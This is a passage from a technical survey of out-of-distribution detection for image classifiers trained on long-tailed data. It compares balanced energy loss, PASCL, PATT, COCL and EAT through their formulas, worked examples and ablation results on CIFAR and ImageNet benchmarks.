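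Neither the uniform distribution nor the class prior describes these labels well, and Choi and colleagues use the measured shares instead. Let $q_c$ be the share of outliers with label $c$, raised to a power $\gamma$ and rescaled so that the shares again sum to one. Each outlier then gets a number

$$Z(x') = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x')\, q_c$$

which is large if the outlier resembles a class that attracts many outliers. The new outlier penalty is

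$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[Z(x')\,\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x') - E(x'))^2\big]$$

$Z$ raises the energy that the outlier has to reach and multiplies the penalty for falling short. (The published equation has the opposite signs on the terms inside the maximum, which would push outliers towards low energy; the form here matches the stated purpose.) On CIFAR10-LT, $\gamma$ is 0.75 and $\alpha$ is 10 (this $\alpha$ is a different setting from the one in Open-Sampling). An outlier labelled airplane with certainty has a $Z$ of 0.21 and must reach an energy of −2.9, while one labelled horse has a $Z$ of 0.036 and must reach −4.6. If both have an energy of −6, the penalties are 2.07 and 0.07, a ratio of about 31 to 1, whereas the original energy loss would penalise both equally.

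The balanced energy loss uses the long-tailed distribution to set how strongly each outlier is pushed towards high energy, with the strongest push on outliers that resemble airplanes and cats. It does not fit outputs to that distribution, although Miao and colleagues describe this method, too, in that way. A prior-shaped target would let such outliers keep a substantial probability of airplane. In that sense balanced energy works against the prior-shaped target, but it is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' scores, which also give less weight to a head-class label.

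Several results support the direction of the correction. With $\gamma = 0$ and no extra margin, the method is plain energy exposure and has an AUROC of 91.92 on CIFAR10-LT. Choi and colleagues tried six positive values of $\gamma$, and all of them gave a higher AUROC, with a maximum of 92.56 at $\gamma = 0.75$. Reversing the weighting with $\gamma = -0.75$ lowered AUROC to 90.75 and classification accuracy from 74.53% to 64.24%. On the balanced CIFAR sets, the correction changed AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

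However, the gain is small even on long-tailed data and does not extend to every kind of outlier. On CIFAR100-LT, the average AUROC rose from 76.40 to 77.75, but AUROC for outliers from CIFAR-10, the nearest of the six sets, fell from 61.15 to 59.40. One reason may be that the network's labels don't reliably indicate what those outliers resemble.

Choi and colleagues also tested the loss on driving scenes, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and the outliers are unexpected objects. The class imbalance there comes from real images rather than a sampling formula. Of the pixels in objects pasted into the scenes for training, the network labelled 15% as road, 15% as person and only 0.1% as traffic light. On one validation set of small obstacles on roads, using the loss instead of plain energy exposure raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 45.61 to 54.58, but raised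 AUROC only from 98.14 to 98.42. The precision-recall area is more sensitive to false alarms when outliers are rare, as they usually are on roads.

### How the training targets compare

Miao and colleagues put these methods in one comparison. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the six SC-OOD sets for the two CIFAR datasets.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform exposure | 89.76 | 73.52 | 68.33 |
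| Energy exposure | 91.92 | 76.40 | 69.43 |
| Open-Sampling | 91.94 | 74.37 | 69.23 |
| Class prior | 92.08 | 76.03 | 70.43 |
| Balanced energy | 92.56 | 77.75 | 71.16 |

Energy exposure uses no class prior, yet it accounts for 77% of the improvement from uniform exposure to balanced energy on CIFAR10-LT and 68% on CIFAR100-LT. The class-prior method is 0.16 points better than energy exposure on CIFAR10-LT and 0.37 points worse on CIFAR100-LT. Information about class frequency seems to add more than the change to energy only on ImageNet-LT, where energy exposure provides 39% of the improvement.

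Even the advantage of energy exposure may come partly from the training procedure. Choi and colleagues report results for networks trained with outliers from the start and for networks trained normally and then fine-tuned with outliers.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT, from the start | CIFAR10-LT, fine-tuned | CIFAR100-LT, from the start | CIFAR100-LT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform exposure | 89.77 | 85.04 | 72.91 | 68.68 |
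| Energy exposure | 89.31 | 91.92 | 71.10 | 76.40 |

Energy exposure is far better than uniform exposure after fine-tuning but slightly worse when training from scratch. In Miao and colleagues' comparison, the energy figures on both CIFAR sets are identical to the fine-tuned ones here, while the uniform figures are close to those for training from scratch. They therefore seem to have used the better training procedure for each loss. That is reasonable for choosing a method, but the 2.2-point difference on CIFAR10-LT then does not measure the effect of the loss alone.

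The differences among the middle three methods on CIFAR10-LT are too small to rank them. The three lie within 0.16 points of each other, while the AUROC reported for a single method, Open-Sampling, differs by 1.7 points between Miao and colleagues' table (91.94) and Choi and colleagues' (90.24). The comparison between energy and balanced energy is more reliable, because Choi and colleagues fine-tuned both in the same way and averaged six runs of each. In that comparison, the benefit of treating outliers differently by class was 0.64 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.35 on CIFAR100-LT.

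Miao and colleagues list classification accuracy on CIFAR10-LT as 81.37% for balanced energy and 74.57% for energy exposure. But Choi and colleagues obtained the 81.37% after a further stage of training with logit adjustment; without it, balanced energy reached 76.22%. Most of the apparent lead in accuracy therefore comes from logit adjustment, which left the detection results unchanged.

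## Contrastive learning that treats frequent and rare classes differently

Training targets act on the network's output. Contrastive learning acts on its features, by pulling images of the same class together and pushing images of different classes apart. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced the version that uses class labels. A small extra network turns the features $h(x)$ into a vector $z(x)$ of length 1, and the dot product of two such vectors measures how similar two images are. For an image $x$, called the anchor, the loss is

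$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|} \sum_{p \in P(x)} \log \frac{e^{z(x)\cdot z(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(x)} e^{z(x)\cdot z(a)/\tau}}$$

$P(x)$ contains the positives, which are the other images of the anchor's class in the training batch. $A(x)$ contains the positives and the negatives, which are images of other classes. The temperature $\tau$ is often 0.1.

Suppose an anchor has one positive with similarity 0.8 and two negatives with similarities 0.6 and 0. At $\tau = 0.1$ the exponentials are 2,981, 403 and 1, so the loss is 0.13. If the first negative's similarity were also 0.8, the loss would be 0.69. The nearer negative gets more than 99% of the push away from the anchor, so the loss concentrates on the images that are hardest to tell apart.

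### Why frequent classes dominate the loss

A random batch of 256 images from CIFAR10-LT contains about 103 airplanes and one truck. Airplanes therefore make up 40% of the anchors and 40% of the images that a truck anchor is compared with. A lone truck has no positive unless the batch includes a second, randomly altered copy of each image. Larger batches don't fully solve this. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* that a batch of 4,096 images from ImageNet-LT contains, on average, less than one image from each of 212 of the 1,000 classes.

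With equal class sizes, the contrastive loss is lowest when each class collapses to a single point and all the points are equally far apart. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that long-tailed batches disturb this arrangement. Head classes provide most of the negatives, so they end up farther apart and tail classes closer together. Zhu and colleagues average the negatives within each class and add a learned prototype of every class to each batch. They argue that these two changes restore the equal spacing.

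Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026) argue in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* that the loss used by Zhu and colleagues can't keep classes equally spaced. It balances the negatives of each anchor but still sums over all anchors, most of which come from head classes. If the classes were equally spaced, the repulsion between two of them would be proportional to the sum of their sizes. In CIFAR10-LT that sum is 7,997 for airplane and automobile and 133 for ship and truck, so the first pair would repel 60 times as strongly. The loss also penalises variation within a class roughly in proportion to its size.

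Jeong and colleagues correct both problems by giving each class's anchors the same total weight. On ImageNet-LT, the ordinary contrastive loss gives a within-class variance of 0.189 for classes with more than 100 images and 0.357 for classes with fewer than 20. Balancing both the negatives and the anchors changes these to 0.196 and 0.339, and raises accuracy from 55.78% to 56.64%. Most of the difference in spread remains, so the weighting of the loss is probably not its main cause. These experiments include no outliers, but a tail class with widely spread features is more likely to overlap with outliers.

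### PASCL

Partial and asymmetric supervised contrastive learning (PASCL) is the method that Wang and colleagues proposed after seeing tail classes overlap with outliers in their feature plots. It adds a contrastive term to outlier exposure:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{familiar}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}} + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{tail}}\big[\ell(x)\big]$$

The first two terms are the outlier exposure loss. The formula for $\ell(x)$ is the ordinary one. What changes is which images enter it:

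- **Anchors** are tail-class images only. Wang and colleagues define the tail as the half of the classes with the fewest images, which in CIFAR10-LT means dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- **Positives** are other images of the anchor's own class.
- **Negatives** are images of other tail classes and auxiliary outliers.

The design is "partial" because it doesn't use head-class images as anchors. The five tail classes hold 891 images, or 7% of CIFAR10-LT, so if every familiar image were an anchor, the loss would mostly reward separating head classes such as airplanes and automobiles from outliers, which the network already does fairly well.

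The loss is "asymmetric" because outliers serve as negatives but never as anchors. An outlier anchor would need positives, and the only candidates would be other outliers, so the loss would pull together the features of unrelated images, such as a carpet and a street sign. Auxiliary outliers are useful because they are varied, and their features only need to be far from the tail classes, not similar to each other.

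PASCL also separates detection from classification. Networks such as ResNet18 contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using the mean and variance of each training batch and keep running averages for test time. When batches mix familiar images with outliers, these averages cover both. Wang and colleagues argue that this helps detection but hurts classification, because familiar test images alone have different statistics.

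After the main training, the method copies the normalisation layers and the output layer, then trains the copies for three epochs on in-distribution images alone, using logit-adjusted cross-entropy and keeping all other layers fixed. At test time, each image passes through the network twice, once with the original layers to compute the detection score and once with the copies to predict the class. On ImageNet-LT, this raised accuracy from 41.32% to 45.49% and increased the model's size by only 0.3%. Copying only the normalisation layers gave 43.42%, and only the output layer 44.57%.

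### Results and ablations of PASCL

PASCL reached an AUROC of 90.99 on CIFAR10-LT, against 89.92 for outlier exposure alone, and 73.32 on CIFAR100-LT, against 72.62. When Wang and colleagues averaged outlier exposure over six runs, as they did for PASCL, it scored 89.77 and 72.91, which makes the gains 1.22 and 0.41 points. On ImageNet-LT, PASCL raised AUROC from 66.33 to 68.00.

On CIFAR10-LT, PASCL improved AUROC on all six outlier sets, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The result on CIFAR100-LT is much weaker, because the whole average gain comes from SVHN, a set of house-number images, where AUROC rose from 77.61 to 80.19. The average change over the other five sets was about zero, and on Textures AUROC fell by 0.7 points.

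Wang and colleagues tested the two design choices with SVHN as the only outlier set, because PASCL's gain was relatively large there. The table gives AUROC for each choice of anchors and comparison images.

| Contrastive loss | Anchors | Compared with | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outlier exposure) | – | – | 95.10 | 77.61 |
| Ordinary | familiar, outliers | familiar, outliers | 95.34 | 78.05 |
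| Partial only | tail, outliers | tail, outliers | 95.01 | 79.46 |
| Asymmetric only | familiar | familiar, outliers | 94.91 | 79.54 |
| Both (PASCL) | tail | tail, outliers | 96.63 | 80.19 |

On CIFAR10-LT, the two choices improve on outlier exposure by 1.5 points together, but neither helps by itself. Either one alone gives most of the gain on CIFAR100-LT. The standard deviations over six runs are 0.9 to 1.6 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.8 to 3.3 on CIFAR100-LT, so the CIFAR100-LT results are too noisy to rank the three variants.

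A second ablation, which covers all six outlier sets, keeps the loss asymmetric and varies the share of classes that count as tail. On CIFAR10-LT, AUROC is 89.45 without the contrastive loss, 91.10 when half of the classes count as tail and only 89.73 when all of them do. This is the best evidence for leaving out the head classes. On CIFAR100-LT, the corresponding figures are 72.62, 73.54 and 72.95, but AUROC drops to 72.76 when 40% of the classes count as tail, which is below the result for all classes. The best share on that dataset may therefore be partly due to chance.

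Classification improves more, though much of the improvement comes from the copied layers. The middle column shows accuracy with the contrastive loss but without those layers.

| Training set | Outlier exposure | With contrastive loss | Full PASCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 73.84% | 76.20% | 77.08% |
| CIFAR100-LT | 39.04% | 40.33% | 43.10% |
| ImageNet-LT | 37.60% | 41.32% | 45.49% |

On ImageNet-LT, the full method raised tail-class accuracy from 20.90% to 36.26% and head-class accuracy only from 54.29% to 54.73%.

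### Outliers that resemble head classes

PASCL's contrastive term excludes images of airplanes, a head class in CIFAR10-LT, so it never pushes outliers away from them, leaving that to outlier exposure. The term directly addresses the mistaken rejection of tail images, since tail images that are far from outliers can get higher familiarity scores. It reduces head-class bias only indirectly, because higher scores for tail images allow a stricter shared threshold.

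The push could even move an outlier towards a head class. Suppose features lie on a circle, with trucks at 0 degrees, airplanes (a head class) at 90 and an outlier at 40. Pushing the outlier to 60 degrees lowers its cosine similarity to trucks from 0.77 to 0.50 but raises its similarity to airplanes from 0.64 to 0.87. Real feature spaces have many more dimensions, so an outlier can move away from trucks without approaching airplanes, but the contrastive term does not prevent it from approaching them.

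Liu and colleagues counted PASCL's errors and found that most of the outliers it accepted were still assigned to head classes. Later methods still focused on the tail. Feng and colleagues describe TSCL, which adds prototypes of the tail classes to the contrastive loss, and Miao and colleagues combine a similar partial loss with a separate outlier class.

### PATT and von Mises-Fisher distributions

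He, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise a different objection to PASCL, which they find is less accurate on head classes than a network trained only to classify. They attribute this to balancing the classes by reducing what the network learns about the large ones. Their method, Prioritizing Attention to Tail (PATT), tries to enrich the small classes instead. It fits a probability distribution to the features of each class and uses the whole distribution in the contrastive loss, so a class is no longer represented only by its few images in the batch.

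Because contrastive features have length 1, they lie on a sphere. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the counterpart of the normal distribution there. Its density at a unit vector $z$ is

$$P(z) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot z}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ is the concentration and $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to 1 in $d$ dimensions. At $\kappa = 0$ every direction is equally likely. At $\kappa = 5$ the density in the mean direction is $e^5 \approx 148$ times that at right angles to it.

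Fitting the distribution requires only the average of the class's unit vectors. The direction of this average is $\mu$, and its length $R$ determines the concentration through an approximation that Du and colleagues use:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{R(d - R^2)}{1 - R^2}$$

In 128 dimensions, an average of length 0.8 gives a concentration of about 283, and one of length 0.6 gives about 120. The average can accumulate over many batches, so it doesn't matter that a batch contains only one truck. There is also no covariance matrix to estimate. However, the distribution spreads equally in all directions around the mean, so it can't represent a class that varies a lot in some directions and little in others. The fitted distribution will also be too narrow if the 50 trucks are unusually alike.

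PATT then asks what the contrastive loss would be if the batch contained infinitely many features drawn from these distributions. The answer has a closed form, so no sampling is necessary:

$$\ell_{\text{vMF}}(x) = -\log \frac{\pi_y\, M_y(x)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, M_j(x)}, \qquad M_j(x) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa_j)}{Z_d\big(\lVert \kappa_j \mu_j + z(x)/\tau \rVert\big)}$$

Here $M_j(x)$ is the expected value of $e^{z(x)\cdot \tilde z/\tau}$ when $\tilde z$ is a random feature of class $j$. It grows as the class spreads out. For example, in three dimensions with $\tau = 0.5$, if an image's feature lies at right angles to the mean direction of the class, $M_j$ is 1 when the class is a single point, 1.20 when its concentration is 10, and 1.64 when its concentration is 2 (lower concentration means wider spread). A widely spread class therefore counts as closer to its neighbours, and the loss keeps images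 of other classes farther away from it.

The formula is algebraically the same as the loss that Du and colleagues developed for classification without outliers. Their loss starts from a version of the contrastive loss that averages the positives inside the logarithm. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) criticises that version because a single positive closer than all the negatives is enough to satisfy it. Du and colleagues prefer it because it keeps $\pi_y$ in the numerator, so the class priors work like logit adjustment during training.

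Every class now appears in every comparison, but the anchors are still training images, and 40% of CIFAR10-LT's training images are airplanes. Jeong and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too, although the effect seems small. When they weighted all classes equally as anchors in Du and colleagues' method, accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose from 57.1% to 57.4%.

Unlike PASCL, PATT does not include auxiliary outliers in its contrastive term. It uses them in an ordinary outlier exposure term with a weight of 0.1, or 0.02 on ImageNet-LT. The third term is logit-adjusted cross-entropy with the logits divided by 0.7, which He and colleagues say increases confidence on familiar images. This explanation is doubtful, because the division lets a network reach the same loss with smaller logits. Values near 0.7 perform similarly, with an AUROC on CIFAR100-LT of 76.25 at 0.7 and 76.09 at 0.9.

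### Feature calibration in PATT

After training, PATT multiplies each component of the feature vector by a fixed weight. The weight for component $k$ is based on its contribution to the logit of an image's class, $w_{y,k}\, h_k(x)$. For outliers, $y$ is the class that the network predicts. He and colleagues divide each contribution by the class prior, sum the results over a class-balanced set of familiar images, subtract the same sum over auxiliary outliers, and rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 2. This gives larger weights to components that support tail classes and smaller weights to those that raise the logits of outliers. The detector then computes the energy score from the reweighted features.

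Dividing by the class prior gives an outlier labelled truck, a tail class, 100 times the weight of one labelled airplane, a head class. More outliers are labelled airplane, but not enough to offset this. With the label shares that Choi and colleagues measured on CIFAR10-LT, the truck outliers would have about 14 times the total weight of the airplane outliers. The calibration therefore mainly suppresses components that make outliers look like tail classes, whereas a correction for head-class bias would mainly suppress components that make them look like head classes.

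The overall size of the weights also matters. Narrowing their range from 0 to 2 down to 0 to 1 lowers AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 91.62 to 89.66, below the 91.06 without calibration, while classification accuracy stays the same. If the rescaling is linear, the narrower range halves every weight, which acts much like doubling the temperature in the energy score. Some of the benefit of calibration may therefore come from the scale of the logits and not from the choice of components.

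### Results and ablations of PATT

He and colleagues compare PATT with earlier methods and take some of the older results directly from Wang and colleagues. EAT, a 2024 method that uses several outlier classes, is the strongest of those earlier methods.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT AUROC / accuracy | CIFAR100-LT AUROC / accuracy | ImageNet-LT AUROC / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 90.99 / 77.08% | 73.32 / 43.10% | 68.00 / 45.49% |
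| EAT | 91.73 / 81.31% | 74.41 / 46.13% | 69.84 / 46.79% |
| PATT | 91.62 / 84.77% | 76.25 / 50.07% | 74.13 / 55.14% |

PATT has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but its lead in detection is clear only on the two with many classes. On CIFAR100-LT, much of the gain again comes from SVHN, where AUROC is 10 points higher than with PASCL, compared with an average of 1.5 points higher on the other five sets. The choice of score also contributes. On ImageNet-LT, using MSP would lower PATT's AUROC to 70.72 and cut its lead over PASCL from 6.1 points to 2.7.

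The ablation below gives AUROC with different combinations of the three components. Versions without the von Mises-Fisher loss use the ordinary contrastive loss instead.

| Components | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.21 | 71.70 | 67.87 |
| Von Mises-Fisher loss | 74.10 | 74.43 | 68.39 |
| Scaled logit adjustment | 84.70 | 72.10 | 72.74 |
| Calibration | 79.75 | 72.95 | 72.07 |
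| Loss and logit adjustment | 91.06 | 75.48 | 73.77 |
| All three | 91.62 | 76.25 | 74.13 |

The starting point on CIFAR10-LT is far below the 89.77 of plain outlier exposure, so the gains in the first rows are larger than what each component would add to a good detector. In the last rows, which are more informative, adding the von Mises-Fisher loss to logit adjustment improves AUROC by 6.4, 3.4 and 1.0 points on the three datasets, and calibration then adds less than 1 point on each. On CIFAR10-LT, calibration helps classification more than detection, raising tail-class accuracy from 70.00% to 79.67%.

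He and colleagues also tried replacing calibration with logit adjustment at test time. On CIFAR100-LT, this cut accuracy from 49.56% to 41.18%. The network had already learned to compensate for the class priors during training, so subtracting them again overcorrects.

PATT's higher accuracy than PASCL on ImageNet-LT comes from the head classes, where it reaches 69.72% against PASCL's 54.73%. On tail classes, PATT is less accurate, at 34.19% against 36.26%. These results are consistent with the criticism that PASCL neglects head classes, but they do not show that richer tail features explain the difference. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of RandAugment, which applied strong random changes to PATT's training images.

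## Giving outliers a class of their own

Outlier exposure needs a target distribution over the familiar classes, and on long-tailed data neither the uniform distribution nor the class prior is clearly right. An outlier class avoids the choice. The network gets one extra output, number $K+1$, and training assigns every auxiliary outlier to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{auxiliary}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\big]$$

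At test time, the detector uses $p_{K+1}(x)$ as an outlier score and rejects inputs for which it is high.

In terms of the logits, the loss on an outlier is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x') - f_{K+1}(x')}\Big)$$

The loss depends only on the total probability given to the familiar classes, not on how it is divided among them. Training lowers each familiar logit in proportion to that class's current probability. If an outlier gets 60% for airplane, 5% for truck and 35% for the outlier class, the pushes on those three logits are −0.60, −0.05 and +0.65. A uniform target over ten classes, 10% each, would instead raise the logit of any class at 5%.

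The score is also closely related to energy. With $E(x)$ computed over the $K$ familiar logits and $\sigma$ the logistic function,

$$p_{K+1}(x) = \sigma\big(f_{K+1}(x) + E(x)\big)$$

If the outlier logit were the same for every image, this score would rank images exactly as energy does. The extra class adds a learned offset that varies from image to image.

### Outlier class against outlier exposure

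Miao and colleagues compared the two approaches on the SC-OOD sets. On CIFAR10-LT, the outlier class raised AUROC only from 89.76 to 89.91, but it reduced the share of outliers accepted from 53.19% to 41.13% at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On CIFAR100-LT, AUROC rose from 73.52 to 73.56, and the share of outliers accepted at that threshold fell from 86.30% to 81.93%. The benefit is therefore concentrated at loose thresholds, where the detector has to accept the hardest familiar images.

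The outlier class does worse than outlier exposure on near outliers. AUROC fell from 83.32 to 82.04 when a CIFAR10-LT network was tested on CIFAR-100 images, and from 62.60 to 60.29 in the reverse case. On artificial images of smooth, irregular blobs, however, the outlier class scored 96.87, while outlier exposure scored 43.80, which is worse than chance.

Remedies for class imbalance also work better with an outlier class. Re-weighting, weight normalisation and logit adjustment did not improve the AUROC of outlier exposure, but when combined with the outlier class on CIFAR10-LT, they raised AUROC to 90.45, 90.95 and 91.56, respectively. This is probably because outlier exposure relies on nearly equal logits for outliers, which a correction for class frequency disturbs, while the outlier class has its own logit.

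### Why head classes still capture outliers

Giving outliers their own class removes the need to choose a target distribution for them over the familiar classes, but the familiar classes remain as imbalanced as before. Miao and colleagues weight the outlier term of the loss by $\gamma = 0.05$. Both terms of the loss are averages, so on CIFAR10-LT, which has 12,406 training images, the outlier class counts as much as a class of about 620 images. This is slightly fewer than deer has, far fewer than airplane and far more than truck.

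The Bayesian argument predicts both errors. An outlier that fits the airplane and outlier classes equally well gets 89% for airplane and 11% for the outlier class, a ratio of 5,000 to 620. A genuine truck that fits the truck and outlier classes equally well gets 93% for the outlier class. Raising $\gamma$ would reduce the first error but worsen the second. The calculation assumes a calibrated network, so the numbers are only a guide.

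The auxiliary outliers are another weak point, because the model can only learn the outlier class from them. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) reports that true outliers often relate to the head and tail classes very differently from the auxiliary ones, especially when the familiar classes are imbalanced. A test outlier can resemble a head class in a way that no training outlier did. The paper's method, AdaptOD, adjusts its model of the outliers during use, based on the inputs it predicts to be outliers. This depends on those predictions being mostly right, so AdaptOD also trains with an energy loss normalised by class and by image, to even out the energies of head and tail images.

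### COCL

Miao and colleagues' method, calibrated outlier class learning (COCL), adds two training losses to the outlier class, one for each error, and a correction at test time. The tail classes are the 40% of classes with the fewest images, and the head classes are the 40% with the most. In CIFAR10-LT, the tail classes are frog, horse, ship and truck, with 504 images in total, and the head classes are airplane, automobile, bird and cat. Deer and dog belong to neither group.

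**Tail prototypes.** Each tail class $j$ gets a learned vector $m_j$. For a tail image $x$ of class $y$, with projected features $z(x)$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{tail}}(x) = -\log \frac{e^{z(x)\cdot m_y/t}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{z(x)\cdot m_j/t} + \sum_{x' \in O} e^{z(x)\cdot z(x')/t}}$$

where $O$ is the batch of auxiliary outliers and $t$ is 0.07. (The published equation lacks the minus sign.) The loss pulls the image towards its own prototype and away from the other tail prototypes and the outliers. PASCL needs a second image of the same class for this, which a batch often lacks for the smallest classes, whereas a learned prototype is always available.

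Suppose the vectors have length 1 and a truck has a similarity of 0.8 to its prototype, 0.2 to the other three and 0.5 to each of 256 outliers. The loss is 1.51, almost entirely because of the outliers. If the truck's similarity to each outlier drops to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.18.

**Head-class loss.** Here the anchors are auxiliary outliers. For each anchor $x$, the positive $x^p$ is the outlier in the batch that is farthest from it, and the negative $x^n$ is a random head-class image:

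$$\ell_{\text{head}}(x) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert z(x) - z(x^p) \rVert^2 - \lVert z(x) - z(x^n) \rVert^2 + 1\big)$$

The loss is zero only when the head image's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the farthest outlier's by at least 1. If the squared distances are 0.9 to that outlier and 1.2 to the head image, the loss is 0.7. Training can reduce the loss by drawing the outliers together or moving them away from the head class.

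This contradicts PASCL, which never uses outliers as anchors because that would pull unrelated images together. Miao and colleagues want a single compact region for outliers, and having an outlier class already encourages one. Their loss separates outliers from head images, which PASCL's contrastive term ignores. If the negatives come at random from the head images in the batch, 46% of them are airplanes, the largest class, so the loss pushes outliers away from that class more than from any other.

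**Calibration.** At test time, COCL divides each familiar class's exponentiated logit by the class prior and leaves the outlier class unchanged, which amounts to giving it a prior of 1:

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)}/\pi_c + e^{f_{K+1}(x)}}$$

Miao and colleagues chose 1 because they consider detection as important as classification, and the priors of the familiar classes sum to 1. On CIFAR10-LT, the division multiplies airplane's term by 2.48 and truck's by 248. The table shows the effect with only those two classes and the outlier class.

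| Input | Logits (airplane, truck, outlier) | Outlier probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck image | 1, 3, 3 | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Outlier leaning towards airplane | 3, 0, 3 | 0.49 | 0.063 |
| Outlier leaning towards truck | 0, 3, 3 | 0.49 | 0.004 |

Before calibration, no practical threshold separates the truck from the outliers. Afterwards, a threshold of 0.02 accepts the truck and rejects the outlier that leans towards airplane. That outlier's probability of belonging to the outlier class also drops, because calibration raises every familiar class's probability relative to the outlier class's by a factor of at least 2.48. Calibration mainly counters tail rejection, because it makes tail images look much more familiar but doesn't make outliers look more foreign.

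The prior of 1 has no effect on AUROC or FPR95, because any other constant would raise or lower the outlier scores of all images without changing their order. The order changes only because tail classes gain 100 times as much as head classes. Miao and colleagues use derivatives to make the related point that, at equal logits, a small rise in a class's logit lowers the outlier score in proportion to $1/\pi_c$.

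They argue that this is safe because real tail images have higher tail-class logits than outliers do. When that fails, as in the last row of the table, an outlier that leans towards truck now looks exactly as familiar as the real truck. Even the outlier that leaned towards airplane gets 78% for truck after calibration, so a detector that accepted it would probably report a truck.

### Which parts of COCL matter

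Miao and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on CIFAR10-LT. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when 95% of familiar images pass.

| Added to the outlier class | AUROC | FPR95 | Tail-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.91 | 41.13% | 56.52% |
| Head-class loss | 91.08 | 35.28% | 56.92% |
| Tail prototypes | 91.23 | 34.27% | 57.10% |
| Calibration | 92.06 | 34.41% | 76.57% |
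| Head-class loss and tail prototypes | 91.74 | 33.85% | 57.30% |
| All three (COCL) | 93.28 | 30.88% | 77.90% |

Each part alone cuts FPR95 by 6 to 7 points, but all three together cut it by only 10, so their effects overlap. The overlap is greatest between the two training losses, as adding the head-class loss to the tail prototypes lowers FPR95 by just 0.4 points. One reason may be the shared threshold, which can be stricter for all outliers once tail images score as more familiar.

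The head-class loss is still useful in the complete method. Removing it raises FPR95 from 30.88% to 32.97%, slightly more than removing the tail prototypes, which raises it to 32.64%. Removing the calibration, which needs no training, raises FPR95 the most, to 33.85%. The calibration also accounts for nearly all of the gain in tail-class accuracy, a gain that logit adjustment normally produces.

On the larger datasets, the complete COCL method raised AUROC from 73.56 to 78.25 on CIFAR100-LT and from 68.67 to 71.85 on ImageNet-LT. It did not help with every kind of outlier. When CIFAR-10 images were the outliers for CIFAR100-LT, it scored 62.05, just below plain outlier exposure.

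COCL's gain over the plain outlier class grows with imbalance. On CIFAR10-LT, it was 3.4 points of AUROC at an imbalance ratio of 100, 1.4 at 50 and 0.5 at 10. We would expect this pattern if COCL corrects an effect of class frequency and is not just a better detector in general.

### Which error COCL corrects

Miao and colleagues also tested head and tail images separately against the outliers.

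| Training set | Familiar images tested | AUROC, plain outlier class | AUROC, COCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | head classes | 95.79 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR10-LT | tail classes | 84.84 | 91.91 |
| CIFAR100-LT | head classes | 83.85 | 87.73 |
| CIFAR100-LT | tail classes | 66.11 | 74.85 |

On CIFAR10-LT, nearly all of COCL's improvement is on tail classes. It removes 47% of the cases in which an outlier scores as more familiar than a tail image, but only 13% of those in which an outlier scores as more familiar than a head image. COCL therefore seems to have mainly reduced the rejection of tail images, even though one of its training losses targets the opposite error. Head classes also had fewer errors to correct, since the plain outlier class already ordered 96% of those pairs correctly. On CIFAR100-LT, COCL reduces errors by similar proportions for head classes (24%) and tail classes (26%).

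These figures don't show how much head-class bias remains, because they don't break down accepted outliers by label. Fewer outliers pass at the usual threshold, so fewer are probably accepted as head classes. Miao and colleagues also plot the network's mean confidence in each familiar class when it is given outliers. For head classes, this confidence is much lower with COCL than with the plain outlier class. If the plot uses calibrated probabilities, part of that drop comes from dividing by the prior. Liu and colleagues later combined COCL with ImOOD, their own frequency correction.

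### EAT

A single outlier class has to hold carpets, house numbers and landscapes at once. Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *EAT*, consider this too varied for one class and use $k$ outlier classes, with 3 on CIFAR10-LT and 30 on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. Auxiliary outliers come without labels, so the network supplies them. At each step, an outlier's label is whichever outlier class currently has the largest logit:

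$$\tilde y = \arg\max_{c \in \{K+1, \dots, K+k\}} f_c(x')$$

The loss on the outlier is then the ordinary cross-entropy $-\log p_{\tilde y}(x')$. If the three outlier logits are 2, 1 and 0, training raises the first and lowers the other two, along with the logits of all the familiar classes. Outliers that the network already treats as similar end up in the same class, and unrelated ones can go into different classes. However, the loss doesn't force the network to use all $k$ classes, so it could in principle put every outlier into one.

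The outlier classes have no meaning individually, so the detector adds up their probabilities. EAT also trains three output layers on top of the same features, each with its own random starting weights and its own labels for the outliers, and averages their scores:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{c=K+1}^{K+k} p_c^{(i)}(x)$$

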